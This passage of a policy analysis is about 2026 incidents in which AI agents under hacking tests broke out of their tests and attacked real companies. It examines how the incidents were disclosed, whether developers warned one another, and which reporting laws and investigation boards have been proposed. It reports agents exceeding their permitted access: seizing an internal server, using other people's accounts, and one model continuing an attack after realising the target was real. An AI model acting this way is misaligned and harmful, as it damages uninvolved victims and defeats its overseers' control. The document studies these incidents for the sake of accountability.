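Four developers therefore had incidents in tests run with the same contractor. The Hugging Face attack was separate because it began in OpenAI's internal tests. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its test itself. It isn't clear whether any outside firm was involved in the Australian case.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public disclosures to a single test scenario, in which the name of a fictional company turned out to match a real domain. But Anthropic says its three incidents arose in three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, also objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Irregular gave no total number of incidents.

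Irregular also wrote that it had waited to publish its account until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. When The Record reviewed the account, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had done so. Google had known of its incidents since late July but said nothing publicly until September, so a reader of Irregular's post would have concluded that three developers were affected, when the actual number was four.

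### Did the developers warn one another?

Several developers did receive a private warning, but it came from their contractor, Irregular. Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI about the website and mentioned related incidents at other labs. Irregular also notified Google in late July, and Meta says it also learned of its incident from Irregular.

For those few days, Irregular did part of an ISAC's job. It knew which customers had used the affected tests, so it could warn them without bothering anyone else. But a contractor can warn only its own customers. It also has a commercial reason to play down its own faults, which a member-run ISAC would not have.

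Neither Anthropic's post of July 30 nor OpenAI's of August 4 mentions a direct warning to a rival or a message through the Frontier Model Forum. Either company may have sent a warning privately, which the Forum's agreement would allow. Anthropic says it began its review in response to the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI had disclosed publicly two days earlier, and it publicly encouraged other labs to do the same. On the published record, these developers learned from a press statement and a shared supplier.

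### What an earlier warning could have changed

OpenAI had reasons for concern well before July. According to its technical report, agents gained unintended internet access on May 26, and an internal team observed some of this activity around the same time. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. The responders took the server offline, and testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed and failed to act on several such warning signs.

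Anthropic found its own incidents three days after the public disclosure of July 21 and notified the victims six days after it. If OpenAI had privately described the June 27 alert to other developers that day, and Anthropic had moved at the same pace, it would have notified the victims on July 3, more than three weeks sooner. The delay mattered because one victim had lost credentials and had several hundred rows of production data exposed. A warning on June 27 would have come too late to prevent the April and May incidents.

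That estimate is generous, because a vague note about odd behavior in a test would have caused less alarm than news of a break-in at a well-known company. OpenAI also says that in early July even the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the agents' communication with one another. The company couldn't have warned its rivals about something its own staff hadn't yet reported to those leaders.

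An earlier warning about Irregular's tests would have been more useful, because if anyone had noticed Anthropic's incident in April, Irregular could have cut off the tests' internet access before Google's model used them in May. But only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer with 10,000 runs has roughly a 35% chance of having at least one breach in its logs, while four such developers together have about an 82% chance. This calculation treats the runs as independent, which overstates these chances, since four of Anthropic's six breaches came from one scenario. Pooling information would therefore help, provided that someone reads the logs.

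Sharing ordinary threat indicators could also have saved time in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face published its account of the attack on July 16, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 20 the two companies compared evidence, and Hugging Face reported that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. If Hugging Face had sent that name to a center that AI developers monitor, OpenAI might have recognized it on July 16 and could have stopped the tests before agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems on July 19.

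OpenAI did send one prompt private warning that summer. On July 6, the day after responders found the compromised server, it reported a flaw in the server's software to its maker, JFrog. Software companies have long-established practices for reporting product flaws, but nothing comparable for reporting that an agent has begun to do something its developer didn't expect.

### A poor fit for an ISAC

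A bank that reports an intruder to FS-ISAC is the victim, and its competitors can usually sympathize, but an AI developer that reports a breakout is admitting that its own agent was the intruder. Withholding the sender's name protects a bank from embarrassment, but in a breakout it would hide the party that the victim most needs to identify. Only the developer can tell the victim, from its records, what the agent copied, which credentials it used and whether it left anything behind.

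The victims are also unlikely to be members of a center. They included a small company whose domain happened to match an invented name and a security firm that was not the original target of Anthropic's model. No developer could have predicted which companies to include on the mailing list. A center could still help developers fix their tests, but someone would have to contact each victim separately.

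Disclosure also creates legal risk. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked it to preserve documents, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company during security testing*. The 2015 Act would not protect a developer from lawsuits over the break-in itself.

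Transcripts of an agent's reasoning are the most useful evidence to share, because they could help other developers recognize the same behavior, but they are also the most damaging. In Anthropic's most serious case, they show that its model realized the target was real and kept attacking, which a plaintiff could use in a lawsuit. Transcripts may also expose the victim's weaknesses, which is why Anthropic withheld most of the transcripts. Irregular suggests that companies agree in advance on how to share such material, which is sensible because lawyers will not settle the question quickly during an incident.

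### Duties to report

Reporting laws take the decision to disclose an incident away from the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives frontier developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These deadlines are much shorter than Google's seven weeks of public silence, but the reports go to authorities rather than the public, and the thresholds are high. In California, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the EU definition centers on serious harm to people, property, critical infrastructure or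 fundamental rights. A developer could plausibly argue that most of the 2026 breakouts met neither threshold.

Members of Congress have also proposed federal reporting duties. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill that would give developers seven days to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department, including a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Even that deadline might have been too late to help Hugging Face. If OpenAI's seven days had started on July 5, its report would have been due on July 12, a day after the break-in began. A June draft described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* would also require large developers to report critical safety incidents, and would block states from regulating how companies develop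 frontier models.

Other legislators prefer a voluntary approach. A bill announced by Rep. Deborah Ross's office would create a federal program through which developers could report flaws in their models. The program would work better for newly found weaknesses than for break-ins, which companies may not want to disclose.

### National standards and an investigations board

On November 12, 2026, President Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology lead and the task force's vice chair, described progress on the standards, according to CNA, a Singapore broadcaster. CNA's account, based on an administration statement, mentions no draft, deadline or penalty, so it is unclear whether developers would have to follow the standards.

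The task force also discussed how infrastructure companies could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Legal protection is easier to justify for a hospital that discloses a break-in by an agent than for the developer of that agent. If the government gives both the same protection, the hospital may have a harder time proving its claim against the developer.

Six days later, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the causes of major incidents and recommend ways to prevent more of them. A majority of the board would have to approve each investigation, and the board could not regulate or punish anyone.

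Accounts of the bill differ on how far it would protect developers from liability. ExecutiveGov reports that nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on the board's findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* says only that the board's reviews would not assign liability. Under the second version, a victim might still use the findings in a lawsuit. Congress has barred plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports in suits for damages over plane crashes. A developer's lawyers would want similar protection before they let engineers speak freely.

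Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, proposed a stronger board in September. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes an independent five-member body that could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings. It would also run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses. ExecutiveGov's account of the House bill mentions no subpoena power. Without that power, the House board would depend on companies to cooperate, and they might have little to gain from an investigation.

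### Would a duty help or hurt?

The argument against reporting duties is that they discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs on its own initiative. If every oddity found in such a search triggered a legal deadline, lawyers might recommend a smaller search or ask staff to write less down, and contractors might hand over fewer raw records. The Frontier Model Forum has warned of a similar effect on sharing. Some electricity companies' lawyers have been cautious about the E-ISAC, which lends that warning some support.

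The case for disclosure duties is that companies otherwise choose which embarrassing events to reveal. CNA reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Anthropic disclosed quickly and voluntarily, but a company with more to lose might not. Google reached a different conclusion about similar events, and as far as is publicly known it was free to do so.

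Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different information. Developers learn a lot from near misses and would probably record fewer of them if they had to report each one to an authority. But when an agent has entered someone else's system, the owner needs to know, even if disclosure is inconvenient for the developer. Congress could require developers to notify the owner within a few days and let them share near misses through voluntary channels.

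Such a duty might have mattered after May 26, when OpenAI's agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts to write files to the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the later attack, but Hugging Face would have learned from a notice, more than six weeks before the break-in, that agents were using its platform in ways nobody had authorized. For Hugging Face to get that notice, the team that noticed the agents' internet access would also have had to check what they were doing with it.
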